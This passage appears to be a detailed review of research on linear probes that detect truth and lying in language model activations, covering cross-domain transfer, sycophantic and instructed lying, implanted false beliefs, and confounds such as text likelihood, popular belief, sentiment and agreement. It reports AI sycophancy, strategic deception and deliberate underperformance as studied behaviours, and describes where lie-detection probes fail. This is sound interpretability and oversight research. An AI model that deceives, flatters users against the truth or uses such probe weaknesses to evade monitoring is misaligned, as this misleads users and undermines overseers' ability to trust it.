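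Waïss Azizian and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion that year in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. As Ying and colleagues describe it, probes trained on one task often failed on others, and the directions for different tasks were almost at right angles. The cosine similarity between two directions correlated only moderately (0.59) with how well probes transferred.

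A low cosine similarity is weaker evidence than it seems that two probes classify statements differently, because the probes may differ only in directions where activations hardly vary. Suppose two probes both give weight 1 to the truth axis, where activations vary by ±1. Each also puts weights with a total length of 3 on directions where activations have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the two probes use different directions. Their cosine similarity is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. But the extra weights move the scores by only about 0.03, so the probes agree on practically every statement and each transfers perfectly to the other's dataset.

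### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

In February 2026, Ying and colleagues published the most systematic transfer study so far. They built datasets for five kinds of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
- fictional, such as who carried the Ring to Mordor
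- ethical, where the model's reply calls a described action wrong or not wrong

The first four datasets have about 1,200 claims each, which Gemini 3 Pro wrote and the researchers filtered by hand. The ethical dataset has 4,000 examples from an existing benchmark. Except for the ethical examples, each claim appears as the model's reply to "Please tell me a fact", and the probe's input is the average activation over the reply.

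They added two datasets about lying. For the one on sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. They then asked the questions again, adding a biography of an expert user who states a preferred answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model drops its original answer for the user's. In the matching honest case, the same user prefers the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user both times, so a probe can't tell the two cases apart by detecting agreement.

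In expectation-inverted lying, the model receives an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, followed by true or false statements. A true statement counts as the lie because it violates the instruction.

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes fitted to any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. A probe fitted to definitional claims, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical claims. The probes also detected some kinds of strategic deception in earlier benchmarks, which cover insider trading, role-play and deliberate underperformance, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe fitted to sycophantic lying scored 0.60 on definitional claims, and one fitted to expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A single probe fitted to all the domains did about as well on each domain as the best probe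 for that domain. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern.

Part of the good transfer may come from how the false claims were made. Gemini wrote true claims and then turned them into false ones, sometimes by adding "not", so "not" is a sign of falsehood in four of the five datasets. But the word can't account for most of the good transfer. If a third of the false claims contained "not" and none of the true ones did, detecting it would give an AUROC of 0.67.

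To explain the pattern, Ying and colleagues compared the probes' directions using a modified cosine similarity:

wₐᵀΣwᵦ / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ · wᵦᵀΣwᵦ)

where wₐ and wᵦ are the two directions and Σ is the covariance of the test data. This Mahalanobis cosine similarity gives little weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary. In the example with the angle of 84 degrees, it is 0.999 instead of 0.1. Across pairs of datasets, it accounted for 98 percent of the variation in transfer AUROC, while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56 percent.

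The 98 percent is less surprising than it seems, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was fitted to the test domain and classifies it almost perfectly, so its scores are close to the labels, and correlating with them is nearly the same as classifying well. The formula also requires a labelled probe for the test domain, so researchers can't use it to predict poor transfer to a domain that has no labels. But it does show that probes can transfer well even when their directions are nearly perpendicular, like those Azizian and colleagues found.

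Ying and colleagues then looked for directions of different scope. They fitted a probe to all domains, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another, and repeated this. The first five directions, all at right angles to each other, worked well across the domains. After removing these and other directions shared by several domains, they still found directions that worked in one domain and were near chance in the rest.

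Ying and colleagues also erased everything a linear probe could use to classify one kind of truth, then refitted the probes for the other kinds. The refitted probes still worked perfectly on their own domains, but transferred to only some of the others. They conclude that truth directions form a spectrum, where some apply generally, some to one domain and many to a few domains.

### True statements and correct answers

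Many of these studies test whether a probe can detect that a given statement is true. Even a perfect truth probe could fail to detect whether the model's own answer is correct.

A probe's low score on a model's own answers may reflect missing knowledge rather than a missing truth direction. Suppose a model gets some answers wrong because it has learned the facts wrong, and it represents all its answers as true. A probe that reads this representation perfectly would have an AUROC close to 1 on statements about facts the model has learned correctly. On the model's own answers its AUROC would be 0.5, because the model represents right and wrong answers the same way. If the model represented half of its wrong answers as false, the AUROC would be 0.75.

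It isn't always obvious which question a study addresses. Liu and colleagues write about a model's correct and incorrect outputs, but their data are answers from datasets or other models. Bao and colleagues did use the model's own answers for one set of trivia questions, sampling 20 per question. Sampling makes errors easier to detect because it sometimes yields an answer to which the model assigns a low probability.

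In the sycophancy data, a third question is whether the model is contradicting its earlier answer. If that answer was wrong, switching to the user's answer may produce a true statement that counts as a lie. This mismatch doesn't cause the poor transfer, since Ying and colleagues got much the same results when they kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly.

### One shared direction or several

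When a probe fails on a new dataset, Ying and colleagues favour the explanation that the model has a shared truth direction but the training data didn't single it out. They favour this explanation because one probe works on all their domains when they fit it to all of them.

That result alone doesn't show that the domains share a truth axis. A joint probe can succeed by combining a separate axis for each domain, just as one direction can combine separate truth features for affirmative and negated statements. Finding five such directions in a row doesn't show it either, since each domain could have several axes of its own.

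A test on a domain outside the training data can distinguish the two explanations. If the domains had unrelated directions, a probe's AUROC there would be 0.5, however many other domains it was trained on. For factual statements, this prediction is clearly wrong. Probes transfer almost perfectly from definitions to empirical facts and from number comparisons to Spanish translations, and the probe of Liu and colleagues was well above chance on three new tasks. The failures on factual questions are also easier to attribute to narrow training data, since fine-tuning a whole model on TruthfulQA failed in the same way. So larger models very probably have a direction shared by many kinds of factual statement, though it may partly track text likelihood or common belief.

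The evidence on sycophantic lying favours mostly separate directions. Ying and colleagues also fitted probes to definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth together and tested them on sycophancy, where the AUROC was 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat model and 0.59 in the 8-billion one. Adding more kinds of factual truth therefore didn't reveal a direction that detects this kind of lie, although transfer was better in the base versions of the models.

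In expectation-inverted lying, the labels are the reverse of literal truth, so a probe for literal truth should score near 0 there, and a probe fitted there should score near 0 on factual claims. The measured score of 0.28 is partway there, and would be 0.72 with the probe's sign reversed. A probe that works on all domains must give high scores to true statements after ordinary prompts and to false statements after a request for dishonesty. A direction that tracks only literal truth can't do this. The direction that Ying and colleagues call domain-general is therefore closer to "this reply is honest, given what the user asked for" than to "this statement is true".

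## Tests against text likelihood and popular belief

A probe that works on many kinds of factual statement may still be tracking text likelihood. A language model learns to predict text, and the likely ending of a factual sentence is often the true one, so a feature that marks expected text also marks most true statements. Later training can strengthen this link. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that developers train chat models to be honest, which makes true replies more likely than false ones. Popular belief is harder to rule out than likelihood because it usually agrees with truth on negated statements too.

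### How closely likelihood follows truth

Marks and Tegmark correlated the truth of statements with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns them. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for their negations. The sign changes because "not" has little effect on the probabilities the model assigns to the words that follow.

To see what these numbers mean for a probe, suppose that likelihood has only two values, that half the statements are likely, and that half are true. If we code both features as +1 and −1, their correlation r is the share of statements on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. The two shares add up to 1, so the features agree on a share of

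(1 + r)/2

A probe that used only likelihood, labeling every likely statement true, would correctly label 92.5 percent of the city statements and 18.5 percent of their negations.

This simplifies a continuous measure. If we instead assume that the log probabilities of true and false statements follow two bell curves of equal width, a correlation of r means that the centers of the curves are 2r/√(1 − r²) standard deviations apart. A cut-off halfway between them gives slightly different results.

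| Statements | Correlation | Percent right, two-valued likelihood | Percent right, bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 92.5 | 95 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 | 97.5 | 99.9 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 18.5 | 21 |
| Negated translations | −0.89 | 5.5 | 3 |

On either calculation, a probe that uses only likelihood does very well on affirmative statements and very badly on negated ones. On an equal mix of the two, it is close to useless. The two-valued version gets 55.5 percent right for cities and 51.5 percent for translations, so likelihood barely helps a labelled probe fitted to both polarities.

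### Probes fitted to likelihood

Marks and Tegmark also built a dataset of nonfactual text that varies in likelihood. They had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, such as the opening of a market report on sweaters, and ended each with either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. A probe fitted to separate the two kinds of ending therefore detects likelihood rather than truth.

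These probes were accurate on Spanish translations but did worse than chance on datasets where truth and text likelihood are negatively correlated. Based on the table, this is roughly the result we would expect from a probe that detects likelihood. By contrast, the general truth direction found by Bürger and colleagues works on both affirmative and negated statements. Marks and Tegmark conclude that models linearly represent truth-related information beyond the plausibility of text. This seems right, even though shifting activations along the likelihood direction can also change a model's answers.

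The dataset covers only one kind of likelihood, which is how surprising the last token is. A model might represent the plausibility of a whole claim along a different direction, which these probes would not detect.

### When the context makes a false answer likelier

Even without negation, false text can be more likely than true text. Von Klinski and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a prompt with wrongly answered example questions and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers. After this prompt, the model is more likely to answer the next question wrongly than correctly. They then measured how well existing probes and their own new probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones.

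In a second test, the model is told to play a character who has a false private belief and may or may not express it. One such character, Nora, believes that 7 × 6 = 13. A probe that follows the character's belief would rank the wrong answer above the right one. The table gives AUROCs for eight of the ten probes.

| What the probe learned from | Wrong answer is likelier | Character believes wrong answer |
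|---|---|---|
| Affirmative and negated facts, plain text | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| The same facts as chat replies | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Facts as chat replies, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly (the new probe) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True facts after an order to be honest or dishonest, logistic regression | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| True facts after an order to be honest or untruthful, PCA | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or not | 0.72 | 0.64 |
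| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The probes fitted to affirmative and negated facts pass the likelihood test, as the calculation above suggests. The probe that scored 0.40 learned only from true statements, labeled by whether the instruction asked for honesty. A true statement is likely after a request for honesty and unlikely after a request for dishonesty, so a probe could fit those labels by tracking likelihood alone. But the training data can't be the full explanation, because the "Did you lie?" probe also learned from replies to honest and deceptive instructions, and it scored 1.00.

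A probe that passes the likelihood test may still track something else that correlates with truth. When the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one obeyed it, the first two probes in the table scored only 0.07 and 0.105. The new probe scored 1.00 on this test too, but its designers had added the questions that tell the model to answer wrongly, to remove likelihood and obedience as cues. In those questions, the wrong answer received over 99 percent of the probability that the model divided between the two candidates.

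Likelihood could also produce a truth direction in a subtler way. To judge "Paris is not in France", a model could compute how strongly Paris is associated with France and reverse the result because of the "not". This would match the truth for both affirmative and negated statements, and a misleading prompt might not disturb it, since the association comes from training. The method works as long as the most common claim in the training text is true, so it fails on popular errors, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

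### Why simple facts can't separate truth from popular belief

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". One of their more varied test sets has the same problem because its labels record shared belief. GPT-3 wrote the statements, people labelled them, and Marks and Tegmark kept only those on which the labellers agreed. One statement labelled true is "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which holds in botany but not in cooking.

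There is a theoretical reason to expect popular belief in a model's activations. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a very small transformer on sequences of two invented facts, each a subject followed by an attribute. In a share ρ of the sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that checks the first fact can therefore tell how far to trust its memory when predicting the second. With many possible attributes, this saves up to

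−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits per prediction, which is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 and only 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99. Even at 0.99, the model developed a linear separation between true and false sequences. It memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, and the separation appeared after about 7,500.

In this experiment, "true" means "the attribute that most often follows this subject in training". Ravfogel and colleagues similarly describe what language models encode as consistency with the majority of training examples. By that definition, a misconception that most texts repeat would count as true.

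This mechanism could also produce the opposite result. It depends on falsehoods appearing near other falsehoods, and in a collection of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as chance would predict. If texts that repeat a popular myth also tend to contain other errors, marking the myth as false helps a model predict what comes next. Results from the small transformer can't show which effect is stronger, because its training data contains no popular errors.

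### Common misconceptions

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, fitted probes to TruthfulQA, which pairs correct and incorrect answers to 817 questions, many of them about common misconceptions. They tested each probe on held-out questions. Logistic regression had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97 across 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters.

For four of the models, they also report results for two methods that don't fit a probe to labels: CCS and P(True), which is the probability the model gives that an answer is correct.

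| Model | Labelled probe | CCS | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives Qwen2-7B's P(True) score as 0.48. Both values are far below the 0.93 to 0.95 that the same model scored on three ordinary question sets, where P(True) did about as well as a probe. Cho and colleagues explain that the model confidently asserts the wrong answer on misconceptions. But if it did so consistently, its score would be close to 0 rather than 0.5. The scores suggest that the models' answers follow the misconception on some questions and the truth on others.

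The labelled probes show that activations distinguish correct answers from misconceptions even when the model's stated judgment doesn't. But the design can't show that the probes detect truth and not popular belief. To the extent that the wrong answers are popular and the right ones are not, a probe could score well by detecting popularity with the sign reversed. This also applies to the CCS result of 0.85, since the sign of a CCS direction is arbitrary.

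Cho and colleagues ruled out some simpler cues. A probe that used only answer length scored 0.54, and the usual probe scored 0.926 on paraphrases it had not seen. The paraphrase test doesn't rule out popularity as a cue, however, because a myth is just as popular when reworded.

Transfer to ordinary questions is more informative, because the popular answer there is usually the correct one. A truth probe should therefore score near 1 and a reversed popularity probe near 0. In eight models, probes fitted to TruthfulQA alone averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on the three ordinary sets, which supports neither account. Fitting to several datasets at once raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models. That improvement makes sense if popularity is a separate feature, because its relation to the correct answer changes sign between datasets and only truth fits them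 all. This might also be one reason why the mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA pairs was so hard for Vicidomini's single truth axis.

### Facts that the model has learned wrongly

A probe can at best detect the model's own judgment, which may be wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) makes this point about probes trained on true and false statements and then applied to the model's own answers. The probes' scores could be wrong about whether an answer was correct, but they predicted whether the model would retract it. The probes may therefore track what the model takes to be true.

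Researchers can also deliberately change what a model judges to be true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes implanting false facts in a model, by fine-tuning or through the prompt, and then applying a truth probe fitted to other data. On multiple-choice questions, the probe's scores strongly favoured the implanted falsehood after either method. They favoured it less strongly on 80 chats, half of which agreed with the truth and half with the false fact. Telling the model to scrutinise its beliefs weakened the effect of falsehoods from the prompt more than that of falsehoods from fine-tuning.

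We would expect this if the truth direction follows whatever the training text asserts. It doesn't show that the direction follows popular opinion. Little of the training data may contradict an implanted fact, while textbooks, encyclopedias and debunking pages contradict a real misconception. A model may therefore represent the misconception as false even if most people believe it.

### Familiar names and obscure facts

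Some studies vary how familiar a name is instead of how many people believe a claim. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested Bielik, a family of Polish language models, on known and made-up names from four domains. Without using labels, two measures of how widely a layer's activity is spread over its entries separated known from made-up names with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00. Correct and incorrect answers about known names were harder to separate. A probe trained with labels reached 0.93, but the two measures did no better than the model's uncertainty about its first token. In these models, familiarity is more prominent than correctness, at least for methods without labels.

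Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, asked whether familiarity affects judgments of truth. They used Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's statements with invented names and added statements about well-known fictional things, such as Bikini Bottom. They relabelled one group or the other as true, refitted a probe, and measured the share of genuinely true statements that it no longer classified as true. Across 21 models, the median share was below 2 percent for cities, 4 percent for medicines and 8 percent for word meanings.

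The models' own answers changed far more. After a prompt with 100 invented statements about cities, the median model no longer accepted just over half of the statements it had previously accepted as true. With fictional statements, the figure was between 17 and 27 percent. However, the contrast is weak evidence about how stable the activations are, because the refitted probe's training data still included true statements labelled as true, so it could easily continue to classify them correctly.

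The evidence on real but obscure facts comes mostly from models' outputs. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked at questions that models answered wrongly with at least 95 percent confidence and ranked the true answer among all the tokens the model might have produced. For the obscure facts in PopQA, the median rank was 42 in Mistral-7B and 16 in Qwen-8B. More than a third of the true answers in Mistral-7B ranked below 100th, compared with fewer than 8.3 percent for the better-known facts in TriviaQA. Likelihood is therefore a poorer guide to truth for obscure facts, so these facts would be a good test for probes.

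An entity's popularity affects accuracy more in some models than in others. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 entities by how many statements Wikidata, a public database, contains about them. For DeepSeek V3.2, the share of correct claims rose from 37 percent for the least popular group to 48 percent for the most popular. For Llama 4 Scout, it stayed between 43 and 46 percent. But Wikidata may be a poor measure of popularity here. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.29 between the logarithms of entity counts in Wikidata and in Dolma, a large collection of training text.

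The popularity of the names in a claim also doesn't measure how many people believe it. Hardly anyone believes "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome," though it names two very famous places.

### A two-by-two design

To separate truth from popular belief, a study needs statements of four kinds:

| | Widely believed | Widely disbelieved |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is in France. | Goldfish can remember things for months. |
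| False | Goldfish forget everything within seconds. | Paris is in Italy. |

Suppose truth moves activations by ±g along one axis and popular belief moves them by ±k along a perpendicular axis. The calculation is then the same as for negated statements, with belief in place of polarity. Without noise, a mean-difference probe fitted to the Paris statements ranks the goldfish statements correctly if g is larger than k and in reverse if k is larger.

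With equal numbers of statements in all four cells, a researcher could measure both features directly. g is half the average gap between true and false statements when belief is held constant, and k is half the average gap between believed and disbelieved statements when truth is held constant. If g were 1 and k were 2, belief would have four times the variance of truth. A probe trained on truth labels from all four cells could still separate true from false statements perfectly, but popular belief would come before truth in PCA.

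*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) supports the general principle in a different setting. There, a probe fitted only to obedient behaviour couldn't distinguish the truth from the answer the model was supposed to give. Only cases where the two differ can show which one a probe measures.

A test against popular belief also needs a survey of how many people accept each claim, since counts of names don't measure this. All four cells need the same format and a mixture of affirmative and negated statements, because corrections of myths often contain "not". The researcher should record each statement's log probability, so that likelihood isn't mistaken for belief. The model must be able to answer the questions correctly, or its errors will look like deference to popular opinion. Von Klinski and colleagues checked this in their persona tests by sampling five answers to each question from the default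 assistant and discarding the questions it got wrong.

Existing data cover the four combinations of truth and popular belief unevenly. The statements about cities, translations and numbers supply thousands of believed truths and disbelieved falsehoods. TruthfulQA supplies many believed falsehoods and disbelieved truths, but as answers to questions, and without a measure of how many people hold each belief. Obscure facts don't fit any of the combinations, because most people have no opinion about them. Von Klinski and colleagues also have replies from historical characters, such as a medieval physician and an astronomer who puts the Earth at the centre of the universe. Many people once held such beliefs, but they are false and now disbelieved.

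None of these studies has all four cells in one format. Cho and colleagues come closest. They fitted probes to misconceptions and tested them on ordinary questions. Under the two-axis model, the probes' scores of 0.39 to 0.66 would mean that truth and popular belief are about equally strong, but the change of dataset alone could have lowered the scores. A cleaner test would turn the TruthfulQA answers into plain statements, add their negations, and score them all with a probe fitted to affirmative and negated statements about cities and translations.

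## Tests against sentiment and agreement

Probing methods that don't use labels do well on film and product reviews, where the correct answer is "positive" or "negative". A probe that detects only the sentiment of the review would do equally well. Agreement poses a similar problem, because a reply that agrees with a well-informed user is usually true.

### Why reviews can't separate sentiment from truth

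Let s be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and let l be +1 if the text ends in "positive" and −1 if it ends in "negative". A simple model of the activation is

a·s + b·l + c·s·l + noise

where a is the effect of the review's tone and b the effect of the answer word. The product s·l is +1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong, so c is the effect of truth. Subtracting the "negative" text from the "positive" one leaves 2b + 2c·s, and centring removes 2b. What remains is 2c·s.

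The term a·s has cancelled, so the review's sentiment can't directly distort the method's result, however strongly the model represents it. But the remaining term has the sign of s, which is both the sentiment and the correct answer. Because the gold label also equals s for every review, we can't use labels or accuracy on these pairs to determine whether the method found sentiment or truth.

The direction c also need not be related to truth. Suppose the model computes a running score of how positive the whole text is, and negative signals count for more when they occur together. The score is +2 if the review and answer word are both positive, 0 if they differ and −4 if both are negative. The pair difference is then 2 for favourable reviews and 4 for unfavourable ones. After centring, these become −1 and +1, so a direction that tracks only sentiment separates the pairs perfectly.

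A direction that tracks only sentiment should do no better than chance on tasks without sentiment. When Burns and colleagues fitted CCS to Amazon reviews, it averaged 71.8 percent accuracy on the nine other datasets. One of those was film reviews, but even if CCS got all of them right, it would average 68 percent on the other eight, which is 18 points above chance. Choosing the direction's sign on each test set inflates this figure somewhat, but probably not by that much. The direction is therefore unlikely to track only sentiment, although it could still track whether an answer fits the text, which would also let it classify news topics.

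Plain factual statements avoid confusing truth with sentiment. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy" have the same tone, so a direction that separates such statements isn't separating them by sentiment. A model might still represent falsehood itself as bad, which would give truth and sentiment a shared component, but this is only a suspicion.

### How prominent sentiment is

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in small models of the GPT-2 and Pythia families. They read the activation at the adjective in the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it". They fitted the direction in five ways, two of which (PCA and sorting into two clusters) use no labels. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarities between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99.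 The first principal component had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the mean-difference direction, so the activations varied most along roughly the sentiment direction. The template helped by holding most other things constant, as with the statements about cities.

The direction also worked on ordinary web text. Tigges and colleagues took the top and bottom 0.1 percent of tokens by score and had GPT-4 judge their sentiment. The direction's classification matched GPT-4's 78 to 89 percent of the time, depending on how they had fitted the direction. This result shows that the extreme scores are interpretable, but it doesn't measure how much of the variance sentiment accounts for.

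The effect of negation makes sentiment a more serious rival to truth. In 27 examples with negated words, such as "You never fail", the sentiment score at the negated word changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 78 to 100 percent of cases. Collin Burns had hoped that few features besides truth would behave like this under negation, but sentiment does in sentences that express a judgment.

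The other result concerns activations at punctuation marks, where researchers often measure truth. In Pythia-2.8B, removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy on a set of film reviews from 100 to 62 percent. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model must have stored the tone of the preceding words there. The activation at a full stop may likewise hold a summary of both tone and truth.

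Tigges and colleagues did not compare their sentiment direction with a truth direction. They suspected that it might split into more specific sentiment features, and *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that a single direction may not fully capture sentiment. If so, finding that a truth direction remains after removing one sentiment direction would not rule out that it reflects sentiment.

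The clearest case of sentiment outranking truth is the COPA dataset, where Schouten and Bloem found that the top direction tracked whether outcomes were good or bad and the next one tracked the right answer. In reviews, sentiment and the correct answer coincide by design. Sentiment is not a plausible explanation for the truth direction on neutral facts.

### What centring leaves behind

Centring removes the average effect of the answer word but, by the cancellation rule, not any variation in that effect from question to question. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* shows how large this variation can be. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of half their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Both members of a pair got the same word, so the added word's own effect should have cancelled.

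In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, the label-free methods fell to 50 percent accuracy on the reviews. PCA, clustering and many of the CCS runs sorted the pairs by the random word, "Banana" or "Shed". On encyclopedia texts about topics such as companies and animals, however, the first principal component still tracked the right answer, and the second tracked the random word. An irrelevant word is therefore sometimes more prominent than truth.

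After centring, a linear direction can't detect which member of the pair contains "positive" or "yes" if the word has a constant effect on the activations, because both groups then have the same average along every direction. If the effect varies with some feature of the question, the direction can detect that feature instead. Nonlinear probes are more likely to pick up such features. Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes, for example, detected negation.

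### When the prompt states an opinion

A stated opinion can leave the same kind of trace in the activations. In another experiment from *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, the prompt introduces Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gives a review, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" (chosen at random), a question and an answer.

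If o is +1 when Alice's opinion is "positive" and −1 when it is "negative", then o·l records whether the answer agrees with her. Adding a term d·o·l to the activation changes the centred pair difference to

2c·s + 2d·o

The opinion itself cancels, but agreement with it remains. When d is longer than c, the first principal component tracks Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

In Chinchilla, CCS, PCA and clustering all predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment at about chance. In a plot of the top three components, the pairs split mainly by her opinion, with subgroups for the review's sentiment, so the right answer was still visible but less prominent. T5-11B gave similar results. T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned relative, showed this pattern as clearly only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

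The experiment shows that some feature tied to the opinion was more prominent than truth, but it doesn't show whether that feature represents agreement. The researchers point out that it could simply mark whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", occurs twice. It could also represent likelihood, because a prompt that says everyone copies Alice makes her answer the likely continuation.

It also gives weak evidence about how much truth-related information remained. The labelled probe did well, but its reported accuracy was measured on its training data, so overfitting could explain the result. The subgroups in the plot are better evidence.

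### Normalising each cluster

The method in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* is meant to remove such distractions before fitting. It averages the two activations in each pair, sorts these averages into clusters, and centres and rescales the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster. If one cluster holds the prompts where Alice says "positive", the average pair difference there is 2b + 2d. Subtracting it leaves 2c·s, the same as if Alice had given no opinion.

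The table gives accuracy in percent for Mistral-7B. The top two rows are for film reviews, and the bottom two are for general claims, some designed to lead a model into common errors.

| Prompt | Top component | Top component, clustered | CCS | CCS, clustered | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word added | 51 | 81 | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion added | 68 | 69 | 56 | 77 | 85 |
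| Plain question | 66 | 66 | 66 | 65 | 81 |
| Instruction to read literally | 79 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 81 |

Clustering nearly solves the random-word problem, but with Alice's opinion it helps only CCS. If her opinion had lowered the top component's accuracy, removing it should have helped there too. Few of the ordinary CCS probes on Mistral matched Alice's opinion. Their low accuracy is therefore not good evidence that her opinion was more prominent than truth in this model. Results for other models were mixed, although the opinion often interfered with the probes, and in Phi-2 clustering made the results worse.

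In the bottom rows, an instruction to interpret claims literally raised the top component's accuracy by 13 points, but the labelled probe's accuracy stayed at 81 percent. The instruction seems to have made truth more prominent without giving the probe more information about it. Clustering had no effect on this difference, since there was no separate distraction to remove.

Another weakness of the method is that it assumes averaging a pair removes everything related to the right answer, an assumption its designers say needs further study. This assumption fails for reviews, because the average is a·s plus whatever the opinion adds, and s is the right answer. If the algorithm clustered the reviews by tone, subtracting the cluster averages would also remove 2c·s. Accuracies of 69 to 81 percent show that this didn't happen completely, but a researcher without labels wouldn't notice if it did.

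Opinions that the prompt only implies seem less likely to be more prominent than truth. In a variant that uses topics instead of reviews, the examples in the prompt show that Alice dislikes capitalism and never answers "company". On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla matched Alice's answers, but PCA mostly gave the correct topic. In Mistral-7B, Alice's examples lowered the model's own accuracy on these texts from 96 to 39 percent. The first principal component was still 100 percent accurate, so the correct answer was more prominent than the answer the model was about to give.

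### Agreement with a user

Chat models sometimes give in to a user who is wrong, which makes the distinction between truth and agreement a practical one. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) varied agreement and correctness independently in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. A user states a belief, such as "I believe 18-12 = 5", and the reply either repeats the user's answer or gives a different one. Repeating a correct answer counts as genuine agreement, and repeating a wrong one counts as sycophantic agreement. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80 percent of 50 samples when the user offered no opinion.

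In the early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, agreement was far more prominent than truth. Mean-difference directions separated agreement from disagreement in 99.8 percent of 40,000 cases. Among the 20,000 agreeing replies, they separated correct from incorrect ones only 53 percent of the time, close to chance. In late layers, accuracy on these replies rose to 93 percent. The late-layer results include no disagreements, so we can't compare agreement and truth there.

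Vennemeyer and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement in Qwen3-30B. It was about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and then rose somewhat. They conclude that the model represents the two behaviours separately.

The same numbers also give a rough measure of how agreement ranks against truth. Let u be the effect of agreeing with the user and v the effect of being correct:

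- genuine agreement: u + v
- sycophantic agreement: u − v
- correct disagreement: −u + v
- incorrect disagreement: −u − v

If all four are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three from genuine agreement gives 4/3 of (u + v), and the same step for sycophantic agreement gives 4/3 of (u − v). When u and v are at right angles, the cosine between these directions is

(|u|² − |v|²)/(|u|² + |v|²)

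A cosine of 0.99 means that the agreement effect is about 14 times as long as the truth effect and has about 200 times the variance. At 0.07, the agreement effect is only 7 percent longer. So the low cosine at layer 25 is what we would expect if agreement and truth had become about equally strong, and it doesn't mean that the shared agreement feature has disappeared. Truth would be stronger than agreement only if the cosine were negative.

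This calculation may overstate how prominent truth is. When the reply repeats the user's claim, a correct reply also means that the user was right, so v could partly represent the user's accuracy. The replies were also evidently supplied to the models, which almost never produced sycophantic replies to these questions on their own. The activations therefore show how a model represents a sycophantic reply it is given, which may differ from how it represents one it generates.

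Vennemeyer and colleagues also varied whether the reply praised the user, as in "You are fantastic". The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both agreement directions in every layer. If the 0.2 limit also applies to the size of negative cosines, the praise direction's cosine with the truth effect v is at most about 0.3 at layer 25. Praise is therefore mostly separate from truth here, though it is only one kind of sentiment.

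Two 2026 papers offer other evidence that agreement is separate from factual knowledge. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a few early attention heads carry the user's opinion to the end of the prompt, where it biases which answer the model retrieves. Disabling those heads greatly reduced sycophancy but left factual accuracy largely intact. The heads carried the opinion however the user phrased it, so the effect is less likely to be mere word repetition.

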